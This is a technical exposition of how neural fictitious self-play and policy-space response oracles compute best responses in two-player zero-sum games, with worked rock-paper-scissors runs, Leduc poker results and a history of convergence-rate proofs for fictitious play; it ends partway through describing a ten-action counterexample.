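# Best-response subroutines in scalable game solvers: why fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles can be slow

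## Best responses and two ways to build an equilibrium from them

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are algorithms for finding good strategies in two-player games that are too large to solve outright. By 2021, methods built on PSRO had reached the state of the art in the video game StarCraft and the board game Stratego (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, *XDO*, 2021). Both algorithms repeatedly compute a best response, which is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent strategy. In a large game, a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn each best response by playing over and over, so each one takes a lot of computation, and in some games the algorithms need a great many of them.

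NFSP is based on fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1949, and PSRO is based on double oracle, which dates from 2003. Both older algorithms are short enough to run by hand on rock-paper-scissors.

### Games, equilibria and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. The simplest way to write such a game is as a table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same moment, and the entry where they meet is the amount the column player pays the row player. For rock-paper-scissors the table is:

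| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a choice of a single row or column. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's rows or columns. If M is the payoff table, x the row player's probabilities and y the column player's, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀMy, the sum of each entry multiplied by the probability that the two players choose it.

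A best response to y is any strategy that maximizes this number while y stays fixed. At least one pure strategy is always a best response, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and so cannot exceed the largest of them. An oracle is a procedure that returns a best response, either computed exactly (an exact oracle) or approximated with reinforcement learning (a learned oracle).

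A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem showed that in a zero-sum game, a player who must announce a mixed strategy first can secure just as much as one who moves second. This amount is called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy secures it against any opponent. Roughgarden (2017) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that rock-paper-scissors has value 0 and that its only equilibrium is for both players to use each move one third of the time. He also explains that linear programming finds an equilibrium of any zero-sum table in time polynomial in the table's size, but this is difficult for large games because their tables are so large.

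Algorithms that approach an equilibrium step by step need a measure of how far they still have to go. Exploitability is the usual one: how much best-responding opponents would gain against a given pair of strategies. Adding up both players' possible gains gives

exploitability(x, y) = max(My) − min(xᵀM),

the most that any row earns against y minus the least that any column concedes against x. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If both players always choose Rock, each could gain 1 by switching to Paper, and the exploitability is 2.

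Papers define exploitability in different ways, which matters when comparing their numbers. McAleer and colleagues use the sum of the two players' gains, as do proofs about tables, where it is usually called the "duality gap". Others report the average of the two gains, which would be 1 for the Rock-Rock pair. Still others report the larger gain, which is the ε in "ε-Nash equilibrium". Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) state in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* that an ε-Nash equilibrium has a summed exploitability of at most 2ε. All figures for rock-paper-scissors below use the sum.

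### Why the table explodes

Poker and Stratego unfold over many moves, with some information hidden, and are naturally described as trees. Each branching point is a move by a player or by chance, each branch is a possible action, and each endpoint has a payoff. The tree is the game's extensive form, and the payoff table is its normal form.

Hidden information enters through infostates. An infostate is everything a player has observed and done up to a decision. A poker player holding two kings cannot tell the deals in which the opponent has aces from those in which the opponent has sevens. All those positions in the tree belong to one infostate, and the player has to act the same way in each of them. (Many authors write "information set" for the group of positions.)

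Any game tree can be written as a table, but each row is then a pure strategy, a complete plan that fixes an action at every infostate the player might face, rather than a single action. If a player has three actions at each infostate, every additional infostate triples the number of pure strategies. Ten infostates give 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. *Lecture Note 6* (Kroer, 2022) gives the general formula, which is A^I pure strategies for A actions at each of I infostates.

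Some of these plans differ only at infostates that the plan's own earlier choices rule out, so the number of plans that behave differently can be smaller. That number still grows exponentially wherever chance or the opponent determines which infostates come up, as the deal does in poker. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) counts about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. Even with only two actions at each, the number of pure strategies would have tens of trillions of digits.

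A strategy can be described more compactly by giving the probability of each action at each infostate. The player with ten infostates and three actions then needs only thirty probabilities, rather than one for each of the 59,049 plans. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this description loses nothing as long as players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have seen and done. A player can randomize by drawing a complete plan before the game or by drawing an action at each decision. Any strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

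Suppose, for instance, that an opponent openly chooses one of two tables, and the two players then play rock-paper-scissors there. The second player has two infostates and nine plans. That player can play well by picking a move uniformly at random at the table, or by drawing beforehand, with equal probability, from just three plans: Rock at both tables, Paper at both, or Scissors at both. The opponent cannot tell these methods apart. The other six plans are unnecessary here, but an algorithm that builds up plans one at a time cannot identify them in advance.

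### Fictitious play

Fictitious play imagines two players who meet again and again, each assuming that the opponent will go on behaving as in the past:

1. Each player starts with an arbitrary pure strategy.
2. Each player works out the opponent's average play so far, meaning how often each pure strategy has come up.
3. Each player chooses a pure best response to that average and adds it to the record.
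4. The players repeat the second and third steps for as long as they like. The output is the pair of averages, and the latest plays are thrown away.

In this version both players move at once. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had them take turns, each responding to a record that already included the other's newest play, and that this order later dropped out of the literature. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in zero-sum games the averages approach the value of the game under either order, and remarked that taking turns seemed faster in numerical examples. Outside zero-sum games the averages may never settle, as in a three-by-three game that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964.

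Both players open with Rock and break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always make the same play and one column covers both. The record lists the counts of Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order.

| Round | Play | Record so far | Best response to the record | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1–0–0 | Paper | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1–1–0 | Paper | 1.00 |
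| 3 | Paper | 1–2–0 | Paper or Scissors | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | 1–3–0 | Scissors | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1–3–1 | Scissors | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1–3–2 | Scissors | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1–3–3 | Scissors | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1–3–4 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1–3–5 | Rock or Scissors | 0.44 |
| 10 | Rock | 2–3–5 | Rock | 0.40 |
| 11 | Rock | 3–3–5 | Rock | 0.36 |
| 12 | Rock | 4–3–5 | Rock | 0.33 |

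The plays come in runs of 1, 3 and 5, and *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that they continue with 7 Rocks, 9 Papers, 11 Scissors and so on, each run two plays longer than the last. Each move's score, the total it would have earned against all the plays so far, explains why the runs lengthen. After round 4, Scissors has 2 points and Rock has −3. Each further Scissors adds one point to Rock's score and doesn't change Scissors' score, so Rock needs five rounds to catch up. By then Paper has fallen to −4, six points behind Rock, so the next run has to be longer.

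The averages approach one third each, but slowly. The record is 1–3–5 after 9 rounds, with an exploitability of 0.44. It is 8–12–16 after 36 rounds, with an exploitability of 0.22, and 280–300–320 after 900 rounds, with an exploitability of 0.044. Going from 36 to 900 rounds, 25 times as many, therefore reduces exploitability only fivefold. By Wang's formulas, reaching 0.01 takes about 18,000 rounds in this three-move game. Convergence is slow partly because the play in round t moves the average only a fraction 1/t of the distance towards that play, so late corrections are tiny. The individual plays never converge, and an opponent who could predict the next one would win every time.

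*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) gives a version of fictitious play that runs on the game tree instead of the table. Its time and memory grow linearly, whereas the table version needs exponentially more. By Kuhn's theorem, a mixture of past plans has an equivalent set of probabilities at each infostate, so the tree version can follow the original exactly and keep its guarantee. At each infostate, the average weights each past strategy by how likely it was to reach that infostate, so strategies that rarely reached it count for little.

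### Double oracle

Double oracle came out of a robotics problem. A robot must cross a building whose map it has, while an adversary places sensors that the robot cannot detect. The number of possible paths is enormous, so nobody wants to write out the table of paths against sensor placements. But if the probabilities of the placements are fixed, finding the best path is an ordinary shortest-path problem, and fast methods exist for that. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, took advantage of this. Their algorithm keeps a small set of pure strategies for each player, the population, and enlarges it only with best responses:

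1. Give each player a population of one arbitrary pure strategy.
2. Form the restricted game, which is the original game with each player limited to the population, and solve it exactly. The equilibrium mixture over a population is that player's meta-strategy.
3. For each player, call the oracle for a best response to the opponent's meta-strategy. The oracle searches the whole game, not only the population.
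4. If neither best response earns more than the meta-strategies already do, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the populations and return to the second step.

Stopping there is safe because the oracle has searched every strategy in the full game and found none that does better against either meta-strategy, so the meta-strategies form an equilibrium by definition. Before that point, the payoffs of the two best responses bound the game's value from above and below, so a user who needs only an approximate answer can stop once the bounds are close enough.

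On rock-paper-scissors, again from Rock on both sides, the whole run fits in three lines:

| Round | Each player's population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | always Rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | always Paper | Scissors | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | one third each | none gains | 0 |

In the second round Paper beats Rock, so both players drop Rock from the mixture and play only Paper. They are then as exploitable as they were at the start, so stopping the run after two rounds would yield no improvement. Adding Scissors next makes the restricted game the full game, and solving it gives the exact equilibrium. Exploitability therefore falls to zero in one step, whereas under fictitious play it mostly declines gradually.

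Fictitious play had found all three moves by round 5, but not in the right proportions. It can adjust the proportions only by playing more rounds, because a strategy's weight is the number of times it has been a best response. Double oracle gets the proportions from a solver, so each strategy needs to enter the population only once.

The number of rounds is finite because every round but the last adds a new pure strategy to at least one population, and there are only finitely many to add (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*). This guarantee is weak when a game has 59,049 pure strategies, or so many that the count has trillions of digits. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that double oracle is slower than solving the game directly if every strategy ends up in the populations. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, where the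 last restricted game is the original one. They expected that in practice many strategies, such as robot paths with loops, would never enter.

### Three meanings of "slow"

Their robot experiments met this expectation. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while a linear program covering the whole game took 104.2 seconds. The shortest-path oracle took 90 percent or more of the running time, and solving the restricted games took almost none. The number of best responses is therefore a fair measure of running time for this problem, but not for other problems. Papers may call an algorithm fast or slow based on any of three quantities.

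**The number of best responses** is the number of outer iterations, with one round of oracle calls per iteration. Most of the theory is about this count, which matters most when each call requires training an agent from scratch.

Fictitious play has no restricted game to solve, since it only updates an average, but double oracle must solve a table that gains up to one row and one column per round. Zhang and Sandholm disregard this work because linear programming handles such tables efficiently, and they attribute all the difficulty to the best responses and the number of rounds. McAleer and colleagues warn that the restricted games may become intractable as the populations grow. Both views can be right, depending on the number of rounds. A hundred rounds make a table of about 10,000 entries, which is trivial to solve, while a million rounds make one of about a trillion. If the restricted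 game is itself a tree, its solver works by repeated updates, or inner iterations, and each outer iteration can include thousands of these that a count of outer iterations misses.

**The total number of game steps** is the number of moves the agent plays in training for a learned best response, or the number of tree positions the computation visits for an exact method. An exact best response to a fixed opponent takes about one pass through the tree, so in a small game it takes little more work than one update of an ordinary solver. Filling in the table for a restricted game also uses game steps if the only way to learn an entry is to play two strategies against each other.

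Game steps are also the natural unit for comparisons with solvers that never call an oracle. The main one for games small enough to store in full is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced. For each action at each infostate, CFR keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. This total is the action's regret, and CFR chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regrets low at each infostate separately moves the players' average strategies towards equilibrium.

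CFR computes no best responses, so counting them would miss all of its computation. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR on a simplified version of Texas Hold'em with about 1.65 trillion positions. They sampled the cards so that each iteration visited only 18,496 positions. CFR reached a fairly accurate solution after 200 million iterations, or roughly 3.7 trillion visits to positions.

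## How NFSP and PSRO learn their best responses

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays, sees its payoffs and adjusts. Most methods assume a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same. This assumption holds in a game against a fixed opponent, but not when the opponent is also learning.

### A fixed opponent is part of the environment

The single-agent problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent chooses an action in some state, and the chances of each reward and each next state depend only on that state and action. Heinrich and colleagues use the fact that a player facing a fixed opponent is in an MDP whose states are the player's infostates and whose rewards are the payoffs. The rules, the deal and the opponent's strategy determine what follows each action. A policy (the reinforcement-learning word for a strategy) that comes within ε of the highest possible reward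 in this MDP is therefore within ε of a best response.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write this step out. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the player chooses a and the opponent chooses b, and let r(s, a, b) be the player's reward. If the opponent chooses b with probability σ(b | s), the player faces an MDP with

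P\*(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r\*(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) r(s, a, b).

The sums average over the opponent's actions, so the opponent becomes another source of chance, like a shuffled deck. In poker, they also average over the opponent's hidden cards. The probability of each hidden hand, given what the player has seen, depends on how the cards are dealt and how the opponent plays each hand. Neither changes during training, so the averages stay fixed too.

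Under perfect recall, the formulas above still apply when the opponent draws one policy from a mixture of stored policies before the game and the player cannot see which. By Kuhn's theorem, the mixture counts as a single strategy, and the player's infostate holds all the evidence so far about the draw. Suppose the game is two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the opponent has drawn either "always Rock" or "always Paper" with equal probability. The best opening is Paper, which earns 0.5 on average. The second-round infostate includes the opponent's first move, so the player knows which policy the opponent drew and wins the second round for certain, for an average total of 1.5. An agent that forgot the first round could earn only 1.

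Q-learning is one common way to solve an MDP. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each move it shifts the estimate towards r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates are accurate, taking the highest-valued action in every state is a best response. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning it can learn the best policy from moves that a different policy chose. When a game has too many infostates to store the estimates in a table, a neural network can compute the estimates instead and generalise between similar infostates.

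When both players learn at once, each player's environment keeps changing. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms then lose their convergence guarantees. PSRO, which they introduced in that paper, avoids the problem by freezing the opponent during each training run. NFSP lets the opponent change, but only slowly.

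### NFSP: one network for the best response, one for the average

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) uses one neural network for the best response in fictitious play and another for the averaging. The action-value network estimates Q, and the highest-valued actions form the current best response. The average-policy network outputs a probability for each action and is trained to imitate the agent's past best responses.

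Each network learns from its own memory. In the paper's experiments on a small poker game, training went as follows:

1. At the start of each game, each agent picks one of its two policies for the whole game. It picks the best response with probability 0.1 and the average policy with probability 0.9. While playing the best response, it occasionally tries a random action.
2. The agent stores every move it makes, with the reward and the next infostate, in a circular memory of 200,000 moves. New moves overwrite the oldest ones.
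3. If the agent is playing its best response, it also stores the infostate and the action in a second memory, a reservoir of two million entries.
4. For every 128 steps of play, the agent updates each network twice, each time on 128 records from that network's memory. The action-value network learns by Q-learning from the circular memory. The average-policy network learns to assign high probability to the actions in the reservoir.

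The two memories discard old records differently because the networks they train serve different purposes. A best response has to suit the opponent's current behaviour, so recent games are more useful for training it. The average has to weight the agent's whole history equally, as in fictitious play. Reservoir sampling achieves this with limited space. Once the memory is full, the t-th record enters with probability 2,000,000/t and replaces a random older one, so every record since the start is equally likely to remain.

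A mixing parameter sets how often each agent plays its best response instead of its average policy. Each agent has to play its best response some of the time because its average-policy network learns by imitating that play. If both agents played only their average policies, they could still learn best responses off-policy, but the average-policy networks would have no best-response play to imitate.

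If π is an agent's average policy and β its best response, its opponent learns to beat the mixture (1 − η)π + ηβ rather than π alone, where η = 0.1 is the mixing parameter. This mixture equals π + η(β − π), a small step from the average towards the newest best response, which is the direction in which the average is about to move. Heinrich and Silver took this idea from earlier work on "anticipatory" fictitious play, which showed that responding to a short-term forecast of the opponent's average can make the process more stable if η suits the game.

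**Averaging by realization probability.** In the average, each past strategy's weight at an infostate s depends on its realization probability x(s), the product of the probabilities of all the player's own earlier actions on the way there. To mix strategies π₁ and π₂ with weights λ₁ and λ₂, the probability of action a at s has to be

σ(s, a) = [λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a)] / [λ₁x₁(s) + λ₂x₂(s)].

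For example, suppose the first strategy's own choices lead to some decision with probability 0.9, and it always raises there. The second strategy's choices lead there with probability 0.1, and it always folds. With equal weights, the mixture raises there with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, because a player who reaches this decision is nine times as likely to be using the first strategy as the second. A plain average of the two strategies' raising probabilities would be 0.5.

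NFSP agents record whole games, so a strategy that reaches an infostate nine times as often leaves nine times as many records there. A network that imitates these records therefore learns the right weights without computing the formula.

### What NFSP achieved on Leduc poker, and what broke it

Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP mainly on Leduc poker, a standard small test game. The six-card deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, a public card appears and a second round follows. Each round allows two raises, worth 2 chips each in the first round and 4 in the second, so a player can lose at most 13 chips.

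NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. Heinrich and Silver average the two best responses' payoffs, so this would be 0.12 as a sum. Exact fictitious play on the game tree (the tabular version) typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach the same level. The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 64 units in the version that the authors tuned, and larger ones did better. (NFSP also learned full-size limit Texas Hold'em.)

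The authors then changed one component at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Sliding window of recent records instead of the reservoir | Diverged |
| Mixing parameter of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | Stopped improving early |
| Reservoir that favours recent records | Noisy performance |

The sliding window is the most informative of these. The average in fictitious play can settle because its steps keep shrinking. With a window of fixed length, the steps stop shrinking and the average keeps moving toward the latest best responses. Heinrich and Silver also tried constant steps in the tabular version, where nothing else is approximate. Exploitability levelled off instead of diverging, and smaller steps slowed early progress but lowered the final exploitability. So the constant step alone explains why progress would stop, but divergence probably also requires the neural networks' errors.

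They also compared NFSP with DQN, the deep version of Q-learning that NFSP uses to learn its best responses. Using DQN alone amounts to setting NFSP's mixing parameter to 1, so agents always play their current best response while a second network learns their average policy without affecting play. Even in the best DQN run across twelve combinations of settings, the average policy did not approach equilibrium. The current policy was also highly exploitable, as expected of a policy that never randomizes in a poker game.

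Heinrich and Silver argue that DQN agents generate all their experience from a policy that can change abruptly, so their data are highly correlated and cover few situations. NFSP agents mostly play an average policy that changes more and more slowly, so their data change smoothly.

### PSRO: a growing table of trained policies

PSRO is double oracle with trained policies in place of pure strategies. Lanctot and colleagues describe it as follows:

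1. Give each player a population of one policy that acts uniformly at random.
2. Estimate the payoff of every pair of policies by playing them against each other, and enter the results in a table.
3. Run a meta-strategy solver on the table. It returns a mixture over each player's population.
4. For each player, train a new policy. Before each training game, draw an opponent policy from the other player's mixture and keep it fixed for that game.
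5. Add the new policies to the populations, estimate the missing table entries, and return to the third step.

In principle, PSRO stops under the same condition as double oracle, but in practice it often stops when its budget runs out. Lanctot and colleagues allowed at most 20 rounds in their Leduc experiments.

The third step can use any solver. An equilibrium solver makes PSRO a form of double oracle, and equal weights on all past policies make it a form of fictitious play. If all the weight goes on the newest policy, each player responds only to the opponent's latest policy. Lanctot and colleagues used solvers that keep a minimum probability on every policy, because a policy trained only against equilibrium mixtures gets no training in parts of the game that those mixtures avoid, and so may play badly there.

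PSRO's final output is a mixture over complete policies. To measure the mixture's exploitability in Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues converted it into a single strategy with the same reach-weighted formula that describes NFSP's average strategy.

With K policies per player, a two-player payoff table has K² entries, and adding one policy for each player requires 2K + 1 new entries. With n players, the table has Kⁿ entries.

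| Policies per player | Entries, two players | New entries in the next round | Entries, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 125 |
| 10 | 100 | 21 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 41 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 201 | 1,000,000 |

Solving a two-player table of this size is easy, but filling it in takes many simulated games. Each entry is an average over games, and halving its random error takes four times as many. Suppose each entry takes 1,000 games and training each best response takes 10,000, or 20,000 per round for both players. Once each player has ten policies, adding one more for each creates 21 new entries, which need 21,000 games, more than the training does.

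### The price of one best response

Even in a game as small as Leduc, learning a best response takes far more computation than finding an exact one, which requires a single pass through the tree. Lanctot and colleagues started with 25,000 training games per round and increased this to 250,000. Over 20 rounds, the total is between half a million and five million games.

Some of this is repeated work. Lanctot and colleagues observe that a policy trained from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour that earlier policies had mastered. In their version of Leduc, for example, an agent starting from scratch has to learn which actions are legal before it can learn to beat an opponent, because the game offers all three actions at every decision, even illegal ones. An agent that picks an illegal action receives a penalty of 14 points, and the program makes a random legal move instead.

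Bighashdel and colleagues still describe the computation needed for separate best responses as PSRO's major limitation. In poker, they used 10,000 games to train each player's best response in each of 100 rounds, or two million games in all. In simulated chasing and pushing games with continuous movement, they used 50,000 games per best response for each side over 50 rounds. These figures don't include any games needed to fill in the payoff table.

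NFSP has no separate training runs to count. Each agent keeps updating the same action-value network while the opponent's average drifts, and at no point does it finish one best response and start another. Heinrich and colleagues derived a bound that explains why this can work. Suppose a strategy is within ε of a best response to the opponent's current average, and that average then moves by a step α towards the opponent's new response. The old strategy is still within

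ε + α(R − ε)

of a best response to the new average, where R is the range of possible payoffs. The new opponent is equivalent to one who plays exactly as before with probability 1 − α, so the old strategy can lose ground only in the remaining fraction of games. In rock-paper-scissors R is 2. After 100 rounds α is about 0.01, so a perfect best response would be at most 0.02 short of perfect one round later. The authors infer that a limited amount of learning per round may be enough to keep up.

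| | NFSP | PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent during training | A slowly changing average, plus the newest best response in a tenth of games | A fixed mixture of stored policies |
| Learning a new best response | Continues with the same network | Is a separate training run |
| Weights in the mixture | Equal for all past best responses | Chosen by a solver |
| What each player has to store | Two networks and two memories | Every policy so far, and a shared payoff table |
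| Ways to measure cost | Game steps or network updates | Number of best responses, or game steps |

If a game provably requires a thousand best responses, PSRO needs a thousand training runs to solve it. The proof doesn't directly imply a number of training runs for NFSP, because the agent may make the equivalent of many small best-response steps in the episodes PSRO would use to train one best response.

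### When the learned response falls short

Both methods use approximate best responses. In double oracle, suppose the learner's response always comes within ε₁ of the best possible payoff, and the run stops when that response earns at most ε₂ more than the current mixture. A perfect best response could then earn at most ε₁ + ε₂ more than the mixture, so the final pair of mixtures is an (ε₁ + ε₂)-Nash equilibrium. McAleer and colleagues proved this for XDO, their extensive-form double oracle, and the same argument applies to PSRO. With ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.01, neither player could gain more than 0.06 by deviating, and the summed exploitability would be at most 0.12.

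Nobody knows ε₁ for a deep reinforcement-learning agent. McAleer and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that such agents are not guaranteed to find even an approximate best response, which makes the stopping rule unreliable. For example, in the second round of double oracle on rock-paper-scissors, both players always play Paper. A learner that never discovers Scissors can do no better than Paper, which earns 0, the same as the current mixture. The run then stops as if it had converged, even though exploitability is 2. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless here because the learner's error ε₁ is 1.

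Bighashdel and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they halved the number of training games in PSRO. They recorded games between the two players' current mixtures and computed both players' best responses from the same records. In Kuhn poker, which is even smaller than Leduc, the records covered every situation, and the method's exploitability stayed close to that of ordinary PSRO. In Leduc, its exploitability levelled off while that of ordinary PSRO continued to fall. The records contained too little data on moves that the current mixtures rarely made, and a best response may depend on those moves.

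Making the players deviate from their mixtures with probability δ while recording repaired most of the damage, but it also made each new policy a response to a slightly wrong opponent. The authors proved that the final error is at most ε + 2Rδ, where ε is the learner's own error and R is again the payoff range. Their most accurate version on Leduc used δ = 0.5, which gives a bound of ε + R. Since no player can ever gain more than R by switching strategies, the bound is uninformative at that setting, and the evidence for the method comes only from the experiments.

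Weak learners can also distort measurements of exploitability. When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, researchers train an opponent and measure how much it wins. If that opponent misses a weakness, the strategy looks safer than it is, so apart from sampling noise, any error makes the estimate too low. In their games with continuous movements, Bighashdel and colleagues trained three new opponents against each agent and used the best one. Each opponent trained for 100,000 games, twice as many as the best responses being tested. The extra training helps, but the estimate still excludes any weakness that all three opponents missed.

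Fictitious play has its own theory of imperfect best responses. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, studied processes of the form

σₙ₊₁ = (1 − αₙ₊₁)σₙ + αₙ₊₁(bₙ + Mₙ₊₁),

where σₙ is the pair of average strategies after n rounds, bₙ is a pair of responses within εₙ of the best, and Mₙ₊₁ is a disturbance. The steps αₙ have to shrink to zero, or the average would never settle. They also have to add up to infinity, or the average might never get far enough from its starting point. The disturbances have to cancel out over time, and the errors εₙ have to shrink to zero. Leslie and Collins proved that under these conditions the process converges to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game. The errors can shrink at any speed, but the theorem puts no limit on how many rounds convergence takes.

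This is the theory behind NFSP, but NFSP may not meet its conditions, because a neural network's errors are not guaranteed to shrink to zero. Heinrich and Silver therefore tested tabular fictitious play with errors that persist. When computing a best response, they used the value of a random action instead of the best one with a fixed probability at each decision. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried.

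## Proofs about how slowly fictitious play can converge

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game, but her theorem does not give a rate. Later papers measure speed by how fast the duality gap, the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities, shrinks as the number of rounds t grows. At a rate of t^(−1/2), the gap is roughly a constant that depends on the game, divided by √t, so reducing the gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. At a rate of t^(−1/3), the same reduction takes a thousand times as many.

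The proofs are easier to follow in terms of the accumulated gap, which is t times the gap. When both players always make the same move, as in the rock-paper-scissors run above, the accumulated gap is twice the highest total score that any move has against the plays so far. Wang points out that this highest score can never fall in such a game. A move earns 0 against itself, so playing the leading move leaves its score unchanged. The gap therefore shrinks only because t grows faster than the accumulated gap.

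In rock-paper-scissors, play proceeds in cycles, each with one unbroken run of each move. Each cycle adds 2 to the highest score but lasts 18 rounds longer than the one before. After j cycles, the players have completed t = 9j² rounds and the highest score is 2j, so the gap is 4j/(9j²) = 4/(3√t).

### From Robinson's proof to Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof removes one row or column of the table at a time. In 1958 Harold Shapiro used it to show that in a game with m rows and n columns, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein add in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2013) that the constant in this bound contains a factor of 2^(m+n).

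Even without that factor, the bound is very weak. For rock-paper-scissors the exponent is −1/4, so the bound allows up to 10⁸ rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, although about 18,000 are enough. If each player has 59,049 pure strategies, as in the example with ten infostates, the number of rounds it allows for the same gap has more than 236,000 digits.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks as t^(−1/2) in every game, however large. Brandt and colleagues note that convergence is already this slow in matching pennies, which has two actions per player, so no faster rate could hold in general. Simulation results were usually consistent with his conjecture. In 1998 Christopher Harris proved that an idealized, continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at a rate of 1/t.

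The usual way to prove a t^(−1/2) rate is to bound each player's regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all t rounds and what the player earned. If regret grows no faster than √t whatever the opponent does, the rate follows. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, explain that this method doesn't work for fictitious play. Each player follows the leader, which means playing the action with the best total so far, and against some sequences of opposing moves this rule's regret grows in proportion to t. A proof therefore has to use the fact that the opponent is following the same rule.

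### Slow play through ties

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found that fictitious play can converge slowly in a simple game whose payoff table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The game is hide-and-seek with n hiding places, where both players name a place and the seeker wins 1 if the places match. At equilibrium, both players choose every place equally often.

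In fictitious play, the seeker looks where the hider has been most often, and the hider goes where the seeker has looked least often. The accumulated gap is the hider's highest count minus the seeker's lowest. Counts are whole numbers, so ties are common, and Daskalakis and Pan resolve each tie in whatever way keeps the gap large. With two places, their run has a gap of 0.01 after 9,900 rounds, in line with Karlin's rate. With three places, they nest the two-place game inside the larger one:

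1. Start at a moment when the seeker has looked in all three places equally often and the hider has used the third place most.
2. The seeker keeps looking in the third place, while the hider uses the first two until all three of the hider's counts are level.
3. Both players now use only the first two places, and play there exactly as in the slow two-place run. This continues until the seeker's counts are level again.

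The gap accumulated during the two-place run adds to the existing gap, and the players can then start over. This gives a rate of t^(−1/3) for three places. Nesting the three-place run inside a four-place game gives t^(−1/4), and with n places the rate is t^(−1/n).

The counterexample disproves Karlin's conjecture as he stated it, since he allowed any choice among tied best responses. But it requires the players to break ties according to an elaborate schedule. Daskalakis and Pan therefore called the version they disproved the "strong" conjecture and left open a "weak" one, in which players break ties at random or in a fixed order. Their simulations with random tie-breaking suggested that the weak conjecture was true in hide-and-seek and in games with random payoffs.

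Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved the weak conjecture for hide-and-seek and for every other table with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When players break ties in a fixed order, play divides into pairs of phases. Each pair adds at most a constant to the accumulated gap, but the number of rounds it lasts is at least the size of that gap. The pairs therefore get longer as the gap grows, as the cycles do in rock-paper-scissors, and the rate is t^(−1/2) however many hiding places there are. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rate for weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of moves, provided both players start alike. In those games, the rate holds however the players break ties.

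### A slow game without ties

Wang disproved the weak conjecture in 2025 with a game in which each player has ten actions. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and small payoffs link the copies. The players use the tenth action only in the first round, where its payoffs set the starting scores and prevent all later ties.

While both players are using the first copy, the linking payoffs slowly raise the scores in the second copy and lower those in the third. Eventually the best move in the second copy scores higher than the best in the first, and both players switch. Later they move on to the third copy and then return to the first.

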